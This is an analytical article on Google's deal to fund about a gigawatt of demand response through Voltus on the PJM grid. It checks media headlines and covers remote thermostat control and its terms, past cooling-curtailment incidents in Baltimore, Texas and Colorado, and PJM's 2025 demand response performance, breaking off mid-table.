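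A customer with a battery can leave every appliance on. Network World's phrase comes closest to describing a factory that stops a production line, especially if it never makes up the lost output, but few people would call a production line an appliance. Cooter's text is more accurate than the subheading here, because he describes customers moving their use to a time of lower demand.

#### Rebound after the event

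Unlike permanently reducing demand, moving it to another time causes rebound, the extra electricity used after an event as air conditioners cool buildings back down and batteries recharge.

A house that uses 1 kW less for three hours saves 3 kWh. If its air conditioner then needs an extra 2 kWh to cool the house again, the household has saved only 1 kWh over the evening. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio varies with the weather, the building and the length of the event. If 100,000 such houses recovered over the two hours after eight o'clock, the grid would have to supply an average of 100 MW more than if there had been no event. Most of the extra demand would come early, when the air conditioners restart. If supply were still tight at a quarter past eight, the aggregator would only have delayed part of the shortage.

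Releasing houses in groups spreads out the rebound. Batteries are easier to manage because software can delay charging until after midnight. They use more electricity overall because charging and discharging both waste some, so a home battery that has supplied 9 kWh might need 10 kWh to refill. The grid has plenty of spare electricity on a summer night but may not during a long winter cold spell, when recharging would compete with heating.

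After a cut, customers use more power later, offsetting part of their reduction. This rebound always reduces the energy saved, but it matters for capacity only when it occurs in another hour when supply is tight.

### "That electricity instead"

Voltus transfers capacity, not electricity, and no one can send the power a house in Ohio doesn't use to a particular Google server. But Network World's phrase fairly describes the worst hours. When every available plant is already running at full output, a data center can draw 1,070 MW only if other customers draw 1,070 MW less.

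There are few such hours. Neither company has said how many hours of events it expects, so take 40 hours a year as an illustration, and assume that Voltus delivers the full 1,070 MW in each of them. Compare that with a data center load that runs at a constant 1,070 MW:

Energy freed by the cuts: 1,070 MW × 40 hours = 42,800 MWh

Energy used by the data centers: 1,070 MW × 8,760 hours = 9,373,200 MWh

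Share covered by the cuts: 42,800 ÷ 9,373,200 = 0.46%

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of hours, but it remains small across any plausible range.

| Hours of events a year | Energy freed | Share of the data centers' use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,700 MWh | 0.1% |
| 40 | 42,800 MWh | 0.5% |
| 100 | 107,000 MWh | 1.1% |
| 200 | 214,000 MWh | 2.3% |

To cover even a tenth of the data centers' electricity, participants would have to cut their use for 876 hours a year, or about two and a half hours every day. Enrolling more homes wouldn't change the percentage if Google's load grew to match, because the share would then depend only on the hours of cuts. Rebound lowers the share further. If customers later used two-thirds of the electricity they had saved, as in the thermostat example, 40 hours of events would cover about 0.15% of the data centers' electricity.

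A home that cuts its use by 1 kW for 40 hours gives up 40 kWh, before any rebound, which is about 0.4% of the roughly 10,500 kWh a typical American home uses in a year. At an assumed retail price of 18 cents per kWh, that electricity is worth about $7. The household could earn $53 to $75 a year at PJM's latest auction price, seven to ten times as much, because the payment is mainly for being available. Network World's wording wrongly suggests that people are selling a noticeable part of their electricity. The cuts can still be uncomfortable, because the 40 hours may well fall during a heat wave.

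The other 99.5% of the data centers' electricity, more than 9.3 million MWh a year, has to come from power plants. For much of the year, PJM has idle plants that could produce it. Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's market monitor, put total load at 404,710 GWh for the first half of 2026. That is an average of about 93,000 MW, compared with a record peak of roughly 165,600 MW. Running existing plants for more hours avoids some construction, but it uses fuel, and any extra output from gas or coal adds emissions that the cuts don't offset.

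At that average rate, PJM's customers use 42,800 MWh in less than half an hour, so the programme is a very small source of energy. Load in the first half of 2026 was 9,868 GWh higher than a year earlier, an increase of about 230 times what the cuts would free in a full year.

Google doesn't claim that the program is an actual power plant. Ellen Zuckerman, its head of energy market development for the Americas, spoke of an effort to "bring our own capacity to the grids that serve us", and capacity is the correct word. Techstrong.it, a technology news site, wrote that the June agreement secures accredited capacity for peak conditions, whereas an ordinary power purchase agreement secures generation. But "a 1-gigawatt virtual power plant" suggests something that could run a 1-gigawatt data center, so Network World's complaint about the name is justified.

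Google has other contracts for energy. On 6 October 2026 it signed a 20-year agreement with the power company Constellation for 890 MW of nuclear power, Stan reported. At full output all year, 890 MW of reactors would produce about 7.8 million MWh, some 180 times as much as participants would free in 40 hours of events. But if the reactors are already operating, only new output from them would add to the grid's supply, and the rest of the contract would assign existing electricity to Google.

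## Planetizen's claim that Google seeks control of homes

On 27 October 2026, five days after the announcement, Zachary Whalen summarised a New York Times article for Planetizen under the headline "To power data centers, Google seeks autonomous control of thousands of homes' electricity". The Times article, by Brad Plumer, has a plainer headline, "To Make Way for Data Centers, Google Will Pay Others to Use Less Power".

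Whalen's text is also much milder than its headline. He writes that Google will pay residents "indirectly", and that Voltus will offer homes and businesses money to reduce their demand or "to let Voltus reduce it for them". By his account, any control would belong to Voltus, and only after a household agreed. He ends by suggesting that virtual power plants may, for now, be faster and greener than traditional ones, which would be an odd conclusion if he believed Google was taking over people's homes. As with the Network World brief, someone else may have written the headline.

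The passage Whalen quotes from the Times doesn't use the word "autonomous". Plumer wrote that many of the reductions "could occur automatically", citing thermostats that ease off the air conditioning and batteries that supply temporary power. A thermostat acts automatically if it changes its setting in response to a signal, without anyone touching it. Autonomous control would mean that the system also determines when to cut power use and by how much.

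In a PJM emergency, Voltus has little discretion because its software only chooses which enrolled sites respond. But when Voltus extended its home thermostat scheme to the Philadelphia area, it also began enrolling thermostats in PJM's "economic" demand response, in which customers cut their use because energy prices are high. This doesn't require an emergency, so adjustments can come more often and Voltus has more say over when they happen. Google and Voltus haven't said whether homes in the new programme will also take part in economic demand response.

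### Who sends the signal

Google wrote in its June announcement that Voltus "will orchestrate" the batteries and thermostats. A command to a home usually passes through at least one company besides Voltus.

Voltus already runs home thermostat programmes in PJM with Resideo, the company behind Honeywell Home thermostats. Utility Dive reported that the partnership began in April 2022 with customers of PPL, a Pennsylvania utility. It has since expanded to ComEd's territory in northern Illinois and PECO's around Philadelphia. These programmes are the best available guide to how the Google-funded one might treat households, although Voltus could set different terms for it.

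The table sets out the likely chain for each kind of equipment, assuming that Voltus enrols it in the Google-funded programme.

| Equipment | Who sends the command to the device | Google's part |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell Home or ecobee thermostat | Resideo or the thermostat's maker, at Voltus's request | Pays for the capacity |
| Google Nest thermostat | Google's servers, at the request of a utility or its contractor | Pays, and relays the command |
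| Sunrun home battery | Probably Sunrun, at Voltus's request | Pays for the capacity |
| Factory or warehouse | Voltus, through automatic controls or an alert to the manager | Pays for the capacity |

Nest is the exception because Google makes the thermostat. Under Google's agreement for Rush Hour Rewards, its demand response service for Nest owners, the utility notifies Google of an event, and Google's servers then change the thermostat's temperature setting "without any manual intervention by you". The agreement's definition of a utility includes an energy company's contractors and agents, which could cover an aggregator such as Voltus.

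Planetizen's headline comes closest to being literally true in Nest homes, where Google sends the command. But Google relays it on someone else's instruction, and nothing in the agreement lets Google call an event because its data centers need power.

### What the signal can change

The industry itself uses the word "control". EnergyHub manages household devices for energy programmes, and its *Program Terms and Conditions* require participants in an Illinois scheme to let a vendor "control" their devices. The vendor can change a thermostat's mode and temperature setting, and can cool or heat the house before an event. Events can take place at any time of year, and the sponsor may re-enrol people automatically for the next period. The scheme may not be one of Voltus's, but its terms show that Whalen didn't invent the idea of control for the headline.

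"Homes' electricity" is much too broad, though. A thermostat programme can control only heating and cooling, not the refrigerator, the oven or the lights. Cooling is often the largest load in the house on a hot afternoon. Renew Home (2026), a company that manages home thermostats, assumes that an air conditioner draws 2.5 kW, while the average cut from one thermostat is about 1 kW. Most cuts therefore reduce cooling without stopping it for the whole period.

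With a battery, the software decides when the house draws on stored power, and so how much charge is left for a blackout.

### Joining, overriding and leaving

Households have to apply. In PECO's territory they can enrol through a phone app or the utility's website, according to Resideo. Voltus' *Connected Savings™ by Resideo* (2025), the terms for these home programmes, requires households to consent before joining. It also lets them leave at any time without penalty, though the payments then stop.

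According to GreaterGrid's *Connected Savings FAQs*, a message appears on the thermostat and in its app during an event, and anyone who is uncomfortable can change the setting, which returns the house to its normal schedule. Participants can leave the programme by email, which takes up to two business days.

A household that overrides an event can still lose its payment. In a programme on the neighbouring Midwest grid, Voltus pays households for an event only if they take part for at least half of it. A family could tolerate the first 90 minutes of a three-hour event, turn the air conditioning back up, and still get paid. Google warns users of its Rush Hour Rewards programme in British Columbia that they may forfeit the reward if they override an event. Households owe nothing for overriding in either programme.

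This freedom to leave is hard to reconcile with the commitments through 2040 that Guernsey described to St. John. Under the existing home terms, a family could join in May and quit in July. If Voltus offers households in the Google programme better pay for a firmer commitment, the complaint about control becomes more serious.

#### What the household signs away

The rest of the terms are less generous. EnergyHub hosts the conditions for Power Savers Mid-Atlantic, a programme that Voltus administers. The data they cover include:

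- the participant's identity, utility account and utility bill
- how much energy the home uses or produces
- operating data from the devices
- whether the participant opted in or out of each event

Energy use and thermostat data can show when people get up, when they go to bed and when the house is empty. Under the Connected Savings terms, the companies may change their privacy policies without notice or the participant's consent. They can also remove a household from the program if it doesn't keep its thermostat connected to the internet.

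A household has little recourse if something goes wrong. Voltus caps damages at $100 where the law allows. A home with a thermostat in the program might earn $53 to $75 a year at PJM's latest price. Disputes go to individual arbitration unless the participant opts out in writing within 30 days. Voltus may transfer the agreement to another company at its discretion, but the household needs permission to transfer it.

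Much of this is standard in the terms of consumer software, and nothing published suggests that Google gets household data in return for its funding. But people accept terms like these without reading them, so households that join voluntarily may not know everything they have agreed to. Planetizen's headline would have been easier to defend if it had been about data rather than electricity.

### Google's links to home thermostats

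Besides making a thermostat, Google combined its Nest Renew service with the company OhmConnect in 2024 to form Renew Home. The new company already controlled nearly 3 GW of electricity use and planned to reach 50 GW by 2030, according to its founding announcement, carried by Utility Dive (2024). The majority owner is Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm. Google kept a minority share and also has a stake in Sidewalk, Energy Central reported.

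Renew Home now runs Nest's energy services, including Rush Hour Rewards, on Google's behalf. It also works with NRG Energy and Google's cloud business on a virtual power plant for homes in Texas.

Renew Home's *Energy Shift Capacity* (2025) reports that small thermostat adjustments cut demand in PJM by 380 MW for two hours during a summer heat wave. That is more than a third of what Voltus has promised Google in the October deal. Households had switched the adjustments on to save money or use cleaner power, and Renew Home argued that energy providers should start paying them for the capacity.

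These links support a more serious version of the headline. Google makes the thermostat, its servers deliver the commands that adjust it, and it part-owns the company that operates the service. It is also now paying for cuts in demand that make room for its data centers. Few companies both benefit when households use less power at peak times and can turn down their air conditioning. When power is short, a Nest owner's house could warm up while Google's data centers run at full power.

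The household would have agreed to a thermostat programme, possibly without knowing who was buying the capacity. The current Connected Savings terms date from October 2025, before Google signed any agreement with Voltus. The gigawatt for Google is supposed to come from new cuts in power use, but the companies haven't promised to tell new participants that Google is the buyer.

This argument's weak point is that nobody has shown that Nest thermostats will supply the plant. They could, since HVAC Insider's *Voltus and Resideo Launch New Residential Thermostat Virtual Power Plants in PJM* (2024) lists Nest among the brands whose owners could join in ComEd's territory. But Voltus's announcement for PECO names only Honeywell Home, ecobee and unspecified "other qualifying" thermostats, and neither company has named Renew Home as a supplier.

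Some evidence also suggests that Google wanted to stay out of recruitment. According to Caroline Golin, it chose Voltus over providers that wanted its help finding customers. If Google had wanted control of homes, it would presumably have welcomed the chance to recruit its own Nest owners.

Remote control of Nest thermostats predates the contract. CPower (2022), a competitor of Voltus, announced four years earlier that it would use them to relieve PJM's grid. The contract gives Google no new technical power over the thermostats, but it does give Google a direct financial interest in reductions in power use that a utility or a rival aggregator would otherwise have bought. That interest would be worth disclosing to any Nest owner whom Voltus enrols.

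### How many homes the plant would need

The headline mentions only homes, but Whalen's text refers to "thousands of businesses and homes". The Times article probably mentioned businesses too, since a Chinese summary of it, IT之家's *为给数据中心腾出电网容量，谷歌付费让家庭、企业减少用电* (2026), also counts companies and households together. Leaving businesses out of the headline changes its meaning, because a few thousand homes can supply almost none of this capacity.

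The usual estimate is that adjusting a thermostat cuts power use by 1 kW. Jotup's *Voltus, Resideo, and Google Nest to Launch First Bring-Your-Own-Thermostat Program* reproduces a joint announcement in which the three companies used that figure. Renew Home got similar results when it studied 25 million of its adjustments across 4.1 million households in the summer of 2025. The average cut was 0.82 kW per thermostat in the first hour, and the company estimated that conventional demand response, which lets the house get warmer, would have cut 1.04 kW.

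The battery figures here are assumptions: 5 kW for the output of a typical home battery, and 3 kW for the amount that counts if PJM credits only the reduction in the home's own use.

| Source of the cut | Cut per home | Homes needed for 1,070 MW | Supplied by 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, gentle adjustment | 0.82 kW | 1.3 million | 8 MW (0.8%) |
| Thermostat, usual estimate | 1 kW | 1.07 million | 10 MW (0.9%) |
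| Battery, home's own use only | 3 kW | 357,000 | 30 MW (2.8%) |
| Battery, full output | 5 kW | 214,000 | 50 MW (4.7%) |

The thermostat rows assume one thermostat per home. Renew Home uses an average of 1.2 for its California customers, which would lower the 1.07 million homes to about 890,000. Other corrections would raise the number, because the cut shrinks after the first hour, some people override it, and some thermostats are offline when the signal arrives. A long event would also require more batteries, since a 12 kWh battery can deliver 5 kW for less than two and a half hours.

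Voltus could conceivably sign up a million homes. PJM's territory has roughly 27 million households, assuming 2.5 people in each, so Voltus would need about one in 25. Renew Home, which calls itself the builder of the country's largest virtual power plant, has more than 5 million connected households nationwide after years of selling to people who already own a Nest. Voltus would have to sign up a fifth as many on one grid in three or four years.

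Still, businesses are far more likely to provide most of the gigawatt. If "thousands of homes" means 10,000 homes with thermostats, they would supply about 1% of it, and the headline is about the smallest part of the programme. For homes to supply even a quarter of the capacity through their thermostats, about 270,000 would have to join, and the rules on overrides and personal data would then affect as many people as live in a large city.

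## What happened when household cooling was controlled remotely

When Google and Voltus announced their first agreement in June 2026, Voltus promised that its adjustments to batteries and thermostats would "go unnoticed by the end user". American utilities have adjusted household air conditioners remotely for more than two decades. Customers noticed the adjustments in Baltimore in 2011, Texas in 2021 and Colorado in 2022.

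### Baltimore, July 2011

Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), a utility on PJM's grid, ran a programme called PeakRewards. It sent a radio signal that stopped a home's air conditioner for part of each hour, which the industry calls cycling. Customers could choose to have the air conditioner's usual running time cut by 50%, 75% or 100%, and a higher level earned a larger bill credit. At 100%, the air conditioner did not cool the house at all.

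About 350,000 customers had joined by 22 July 2011, when the temperature in Baltimore reached 108 degrees Fahrenheit and a transformer at a BGE substation overheated. BGE took the transformer out of service. PJM declared an emergency, the first since the state approved the programmes, according to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *The EmPower Maryland Energy Efficiency Act Standard Report of 2012* (2012). In ordinary events, BGE had cycled everyone at 50%, whatever level they had chosen. For the first time, customers who had chosen higher levels lost as much cooling as they had agreed to.

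The emergency lasted 6 hours and 34 minutes. BGE then held everyone at 50% for another 71 minutes to return the system to normal gradually, bringing the average to 7.75 hours. About 70,000 customers, or one in five, had no air conditioning from 11:30 a.m. until late that night, according to the Associated Press' *BGE Sorry For Long AC Shutoffs During Heat Wave* (2011). The commission's average implies that cooling typically returned at about 7:15 p.m. Some homes waited longer because BGE's radio network was overloaded. A Baltimore Sun article, *Energy-saving plan angers BGE customers as AC goes out* (2011), describes a man whose online record showed his cooling restored at 6:46 p.m., though it didn't start until 8 p.m. A woman in Gambrills called BGE to leave the programme after nearly six hours without cooling, when her upstairs had passed 90 degrees.

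BGE received 41,000 calls between Friday and Monday morning, NBC Washington reported. Some were probably repeat calls from people who couldn't get through. During an emergency, BGE allowed overrides only for health reasons and only on request, so a sick customer may have had to compete with thousands of other callers for a line.

A spokeswoman for the commission said that weekend that BGE had done nothing wrong, because everything was in the agreement. The commission's report the following March was more critical, attributing the day's major problems to "shortcomings in participant education and communication". Participants had forgotten which level they had chosen, didn't know that PJM had declared an emergency, and had never experienced more than 50% cycling. One customer told the Sun that a BGE operator had described the usual interruption as about four hours in mid-afternoon. A BGE executive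 conceded that operators might have said this, but pointed out that the written materials set no such limit.

BGE apologised by letter, promised more call-centre staff and worked on its signalling system so that urgent commands would go first. By the next summer, customers could get individual emails about events, ElectricNet (2012) reported. The executive had also suggested that BGE might let all customers override an emergency, but they still can't, according to BGE's *Emergency Air Conditioning Load Management Events*, which also warns that events can last ten hours or longer. The complete shut-offs continued until May 2026, when BGE moved every participant to 50%, according to its *Air Conditioning Program Thermostat Quick Reference Guide*.

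#### Long events in 2025

Long events still happen on PJM. On 11 August 2025, a power plant near Baltimore disconnected from BGE's system. PJM called for cuts in the area from 10:00 or 10:45 a.m., depending on the resource, until 8 p.m. (PJM, *Dispatched Demand Response August 11, 2025*, 2025). The BayNet's *BGE Warns Of Possible Blackouts After Power Plant Disconnection* reported that BGE cycled air conditioners at up to 100% with no override, and adjusted the thermostats in a newer programme by up to 4 degrees. BGE lifted its emergency measures at about 6:30 p.m.

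The forecast high was only in the mid-80s, so the houses would have warmed much less than in 2011. The cuts were meant to prevent outages, but they were not enough, and PJM had BGE disconnect about 4,000 customers for half an hour. ReliabilityFirst's *August 2025 Baltimore Load Shed Event RF Analysis* (2025) attributes the problem to local power lines at risk of overloading, not to a regional lack of generation.

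A wider event that June ran from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. across the Mid-Atlantic, according to PJM's *Dispatched Demand Response June 23, 24, 25, 2025* (2025). An aggregator could avoid calling on any household for all seven hours by splitting its homes into two groups and using each for half the time, but it would then need about twice as many homes to deliver the same cut.

### Texas, June 2021

In mid-June 2021, the Texas grid operator asked residents to set their thermostats to 78 degrees to save power. That week, a mother in Deer Park, near Houston, woke from an afternoon nap with her daughters, one of them three months old, to find everyone sweating. The house had reached 78 degrees, though nobody in the family had touched the thermostat, according to KSDK's *'Woke up sweating'*.

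The family's thermostat was enrolled in Smart Savers Texas, a programme run by EnergyHub. CenterPoint, which owns the power lines around Houston, told KPRC 2 that it had held a test from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. on 16 June (*Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely*, 2021). It runs two such tests a year, and this one fell in the same week as the grid operator's appeal. For the test, EnergyHub raised the temperature settings of enrolled thermostats by up to 4 degrees. Neither company said how many homes the test affected.

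Households could cancel the adjustment at any time, but some didn't know they were in the programme. The Deer Park thermostat had come with a home security package a few years earlier. EnergyHub said all its participants accept the terms in an app and get a confirmation by email. Participants get an entry in a draw for $5,000 towards their energy bills for each event.

The Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that Texas power companies had raised people's thermostats "without their permission". In *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, Mulder (2021) rated this claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact because the households had agreed. He acknowledged that some weren't fully aware of what they had agreed to.

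The adjustments were mild. Mulder reported that participants had agreed to between two and ten events a summer, and the Deer Park house had reached only the temperature the grid operator was asking everyone to choose. The father, who removed the thermostat from the programme, said, "I wouldn't want anybody else controlling my things for me." He objected to the principle, so a smaller adjustment wouldn't have satisfied him. Effective notice when he got the thermostat might at least have prevented the surprise.

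Texas has since regulated similar programmes, though not necessarily because of these complaints. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Goal for Average Total Residential Load Reduction* requires enrolment to end when the household leaves the electricity retailer that signed it up, which gives some protection to people who have forgotten they joined. But the rule covers programmes offered by retailers, so it may not apply to one like Smart Savers Texas, which was run for the company that owned the lines.

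### Colorado, August 2022

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of 22,000 Colorado customers for several hours. An unexpected outage had occurred in Pueblo while temperatures were in the 90s and air conditioning use was heavy. In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, a man in Arvada says he tried to turn up the cooling and found the thermostat fixed at 78 or 79 degrees. He had overridden Xcel's messages before and did not know the company could prevent it.

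All 22,000 had joined a programme called AC Rewards, which paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. Its terms normally let customers override Xcel's thermostat settings, except in "energy emergencies", according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022). Xcel had never before used that exception in the programme's six years. An Xcel vice president defended the lock, saying it was "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful. Denver7's report does not mention any change to the terms.

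Customers wrote on social media that their homes had reached 88 degrees. This is possible but can't have been typical if the thermostats were set to 78 or 79, because a working air conditioner would normally start well before then. Some of those homes may have had a higher setting or equipment too weak for the weather. News reports also draw on the people who complained, so the temperatures they give reflect the worst cases.

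### How quickly a house warms

Three other Maryland utilities, Pepco, Delmarva Power and the Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative, also used their air-conditioning programmes during the July 2011 heat wave, for economic reasons. The Maryland Public Service Commission recorded no unusually long events and no unusual number of calls. Customers may have noticed the heat, but they evidently tolerated it. This is the best support in the record for Voltus's promise, and it suggests that the trouble in Baltimore came from how long and how deeply BGE cut the cooling.

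A simple calculation shows why these matter so much. Suppose a house is at 74 degrees when an event starts and would eventually reach 100 with no cooling. It warms quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches 100:

Temperature after *t* hours = 100 − 26 × e^(−*t* ÷ 10)

The 10 represents how well the house keeps heat out. A leaky house might have a 5 and would reach each temperature in half the time. With 50% cycling, the house gets half the cooling that was holding it at 74, so it drifts towards 87. If the utility instead raises the thermostat by 4 degrees, the air conditioner starts again once the house reaches 78. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

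| Length of event | Cooling off | 50% cycling | Thermostat raised 4 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 79 | 76 | 78 |
| 4 hours | 83 | 78 | 78 |
| 7.75 hours | 88 | 81 | 78 |
| 10 hours | 90 | 82 | 78 |

The three methods differ by only about 3 degrees in the first two hours, but by 12 after ten hours. Raising the thermostat setting limits how hot the house gets, provided the air conditioner is strong enough to hold that setting, while cycling sets no limit. BGE's newer programme, Connected Rewards, adjusts thermostats by up to 4 degrees, as do most of the thermostat programmes that Voltus could draw on, so a repeat of the worst Baltimore temperatures is unlikely.

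The Deer Park family noticed when their home warmed to 78 degrees. Someone at work all afternoon would not notice, and neither would someone whose air conditioner kept running as usual on battery power. Voltus gave no indoor temperatures or override rates to support its promise that people would not notice. Override rates would be a good test, because people who are uncomfortable can cancel the adjustment.

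### Power saved, payments and drop-outs

The table compares the cuts utilities reported from household cooling. The 2025 figures come from the Maryland Public Service Commission's *2026 EmPOWER Maryland Energy Efficiency Act Standard Report* (2026), and the San Antonio figures from Mulder. Each average is the number of megawatts divided by the number of participants or devices.

| Programme | Participants or devices | Reported cut | Average | Payment |
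|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, July 2011 | about 350,000 | 500–600 MW | 1.4–1.7 kW | $50–$100 a year |
| BGE, 2025 | 286,318 | 242 MW | 0.85 kW | $50 a year |
| Pepco, 2025 | 217,368 | 247 MW | 1.14 kW | $40–$80 a year |
| Delmarva Power, 2025 | 38,034 | 37 MW | 0.97 kW | $40–$80 a year |
| San Antonio, 2021 | about 150,000 | 128 MW | 0.85 kW | $85 |

Only the 2011 row describes an actual event, and it relies on BGE's own estimates. Two days after the event, the company announced a cut of more than 600 MW (Associated Press, 2011). A year later, it said the programme had saved more than 500 MW in 2011. The other rows give what the utilities say their programmes can deliver. Those figures are close to the usual assumption of 1 kW per thermostat, but none comes from a field trial with a comparison group.

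BGE got roughly twice as large a power reduction from each household in 2011 as it now expects. The weather was extreme, some customers had agreed to lose all their cooling, and hardly anyone could override the cuts. Voltus could supply 1,070 MW with about 630,000 homes if each cut 1.7 kW, compared with 1.3 million at the 0.82 kW that Renew Home measured for gentle adjustments. An aggregator therefore has a commercial reason to ask for deeper cuts and firmer commitments, the conditions that led to the complaints in Baltimore.

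A BGE customer at the 100% level earned $100 a year, or $200 in the first year, and had to go without cooling for most of the hottest day in 2011. BGE said at the time that it passed on everything PJM paid it for the cuts. A home whose thermostat is controlled remotely might earn $53 to $75 a year from Voltus at PJM's latest auction price. That seems reasonable for a few mild adjustments, especially compared with the Texas prize draw, but it is poor compensation for a day like the one in Baltimore.

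Even so, few people left. Within days, 2,500 BGE customers had withdrawn and another 1,300 had changed their terms, according to WJZ's *Md. To Review BGE Energy-Saving Program Complaints*. Those groups were 0.7% and 0.4% of those enrolled. Some customers wrote to thank BGE for helping to avoid a blackout. The low figure doesn't prove that the rest were content, because some may have stayed only because they were away that day, were on the 50% level, or didn't get round to leaving.

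BGE's count of installed devices fell by about 20%, from 356,701 at the end of 2011 to 286,318 at the end of 2025, even though BGE stopped accepting new participants in April 2020. This looks encouraging for a contract meant to run through 2040, but much of the retention may come from a rule that Voltus can't rely on if each new household has to consent. The devices stay behind when people move, and BGE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that anyone who moves into a home with a PeakRewards device joins automatically at the 50% level.

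### Unequal effects among households

Automatic enrolment is hardest to justify for tenants, who move often and may not recognise a switch on an outdoor air conditioner. A new tenant gets the bill credits and can leave the programme by phone, but never chose to join it. If the first cycling event that summer is an emergency, the tenant can't override it or leave the programme until it ends.

The same rise in temperature is more dangerous for older and ill people. BGE used to advise households with elderly people, children, pets or health concerns to choose 50% cycling, or to call and discuss their options. Everyone is now at 50%, so a household that finds this too hot can't choose a lower level. It can call the medical hotline during an event, or leave the programme, which BGE doesn't let people rejoin.

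In 2023, the Texas Legislature required that these programmes not affect "the critical needs of vulnerable populations". The state's rule protects two legally defined groups, "critical care" and "chronic condition" customers. A healthy 80-year-old who belongs to neither group gets no special protection under it, though a hot house could be dangerous for them.

Some households can't earn anything because they lack the equipment. In the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.186*, the state's consumer counsel pointed out that low- and moderate-income customers without internet access can't use smart thermostats. The commission agreed that these customers couldn't take part but declined to change the rule. This was less of a problem for PeakRewards because its switches respond to a radio signal. Connected Rewards, the programme BGE now offers to new participants,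 requires a smart thermostat, though BGE provides some customers with one at no extra cost.

In Maryland, BGE recovers the cost of the credits through a charge on all its residential customers, including those who can't join the programme. Under the Voltus contract, Google provides the money, so a household without a thermostat or air conditioner gets no payment but doesn't have to fund payments to others.

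### What people understood when they volunteered

The companies gave much the same defence in all three states, that customers had volunteered and got something in return. This is accurate except for people who moved into a home that was already enrolled. Many customers clearly accept the arrangement. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents utility customers, has recommended that the state direct utilities to use their existing thermostat programmes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that remote control is inherently an abuse of households.

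Customers who complained had often misunderstood the most important part of the agreement. In Baltimore and Colorado, years of mild cooling cutbacks had led people to expect short interruptions or a working override. The agreements had always included emergency terms, but the companies first used them when people badly wanted cooling. In Texas, customers misunderstood whether their household had joined at all.

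Voltus's existing home terms let people override remote changes to their cooling. If the Google programme keeps those terms, they would prevent a lockout like Colorado's, but not the other misunderstandings. Most demand response revenue in PJM comes from standing by for emergencies, so a household could go years without a severe event, and by the 2030s it may have forgotten what it signed.

In 2012 the Maryland commission proposed that BGE cycle customers' air conditioners at the full level they had chosen during ordinary events, which rarely exceed four hours, so that customers would learn before an emergency how warm their homes get. PJM's requirement for a test in years without an emergency could serve the same purpose, but BGE has tended to plan its test for late September, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., to minimise inconvenience. Customers learn very little from a test at that time of year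 about how warm their homes would get on a July afternoon.

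## Whether paid cuts in demand arrive when the grid calls

A test in mild September weather gives PJM and customers little information. Real events are better evidence, and PJM has called on demand response on at least ten days since June 2025. In summer 2025, customers delivered 67% of the cuts they had sold. If Voltus did no better, a nominal gigawatt would provide about 670 MW when PJM needed it. That shortfall would be a much stronger argument against the name "power plant" than the lack of a generator.

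### Six events in summer 2025

Langbein (2025) reported the results below to PJM's members in *Load Management Event Performance (Summer 2025) and Associated Next Steps*. The commitments are in nominal megawatts and cover only the customers PJM called on to cut power use.

| Event | Area | Notice | Approximate length | Committed | Delivered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 1–2 hours | 7 hours | 1,387 MW | 876 MW | 63% |
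| 24 June | All of PJM | 1–2 hours | 7 hours | 4,053 MW | 2,936 MW | 72% |
| 25 June | Mid-Atlantic, Dominion and Allegheny | 1–2 hours | 4 hours | 1,687 MW | 1,041 MW | 62% |
| 28 July | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion | 1–2 hours | 5 hours | 571 MW | 386 MW | 68% |
| 29 July | All of PJM | 1–2 hours | 6 hours | 4,038 MW | 2,607 MW | 65% |
| 11 August | Baltimore | 30 minutes–2 hours | 10 hours | 226 MW | 120 MW | 53% |

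Pete Langbein, who manages demand response operations at PJM, said earlier results had been "north of 90%", according to S&P Global's *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (2025). A PJM control room manager called the new results "very concerning".

Aggregators did worse than the total suggests, delivering 61% of what they had committed, while utilities running their own programmes delivered 112%. Langbein did not know why the cuts had fallen short, but his instructions to aggregators for the following winter suggest two of the problems. He told them that customers must cut power when PJM tells them to, without first working out whether it is worth their while. He also told aggregators to stop reporting the megawatts they had sold as their estimate of how much customers would cut. PJM's operators use those estimates to manage emergencies, and in summer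 2025 the estimates were too high.

The market monitor got almost the same result by a different method. Monitoring Analytics' *Summer 2025 Demand Response Performance* (2025) puts delivery at 70% for both the June and July events.

PJM's figures do not identify individual aggregators, so Voltus may have done better or worse than 61%. The four largest companies hold about 87% of PJM's committed demand response, and one or two poor performers among them could explain much of the shortfall. At the aggregators' average, 1,070 MW of enrolled cuts would yield about 650 MW, and Voltus would have to enrol roughly 1,750 MW to deliver 1,070 MW. An aggregator can protect itself by promising less than it enrols, but then it must pay more participants for each megawatt it sells.

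Customers' power cuts on 24 June were useful because PJM had few alternatives that day. They totaled 2,936 MW, about the output of three large nuclear reactors, but PJM had been counting on another 1,117 MW.

### Measuring a cut from the wrong starting point

On Sunday 25 January 2026, PJM called on customers around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's territory to cut their power use from 2:30 p.m. to 7 p.m. PJM scored their performance at about 100%. The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, scored it at about 50% in its *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ* (2026), which also gives a figure of 58%.

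They disagreed about where to start measuring. Many customers promise to come down to a fixed level of use, whatever they are using when PJM calls. PJM measures the cut from the customer's "peak load contribution", which is typically based on its use in five of the grid's highest hours. The monitor measures it from the customer's baseline for that day:

PJM's score = (peak load contribution − metered use) ÷ (peak load contribution − promised level)

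Monitor's score = (baseline − metered use) ÷ (baseline − promised level)

For example, a workshop with a peak load contribution of 1,000 kW that has promised to reduce its load to 600 kW has sold a cut of 400 kW. The table uses invented numbers to show what PJM would credit the workshop on four different days.

| Day | Use without a call | Metered use | Cut PJM credits | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
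| Normal day, keeps its promise | 1,000 kW | 600 kW | 400 kW | 400 kW |
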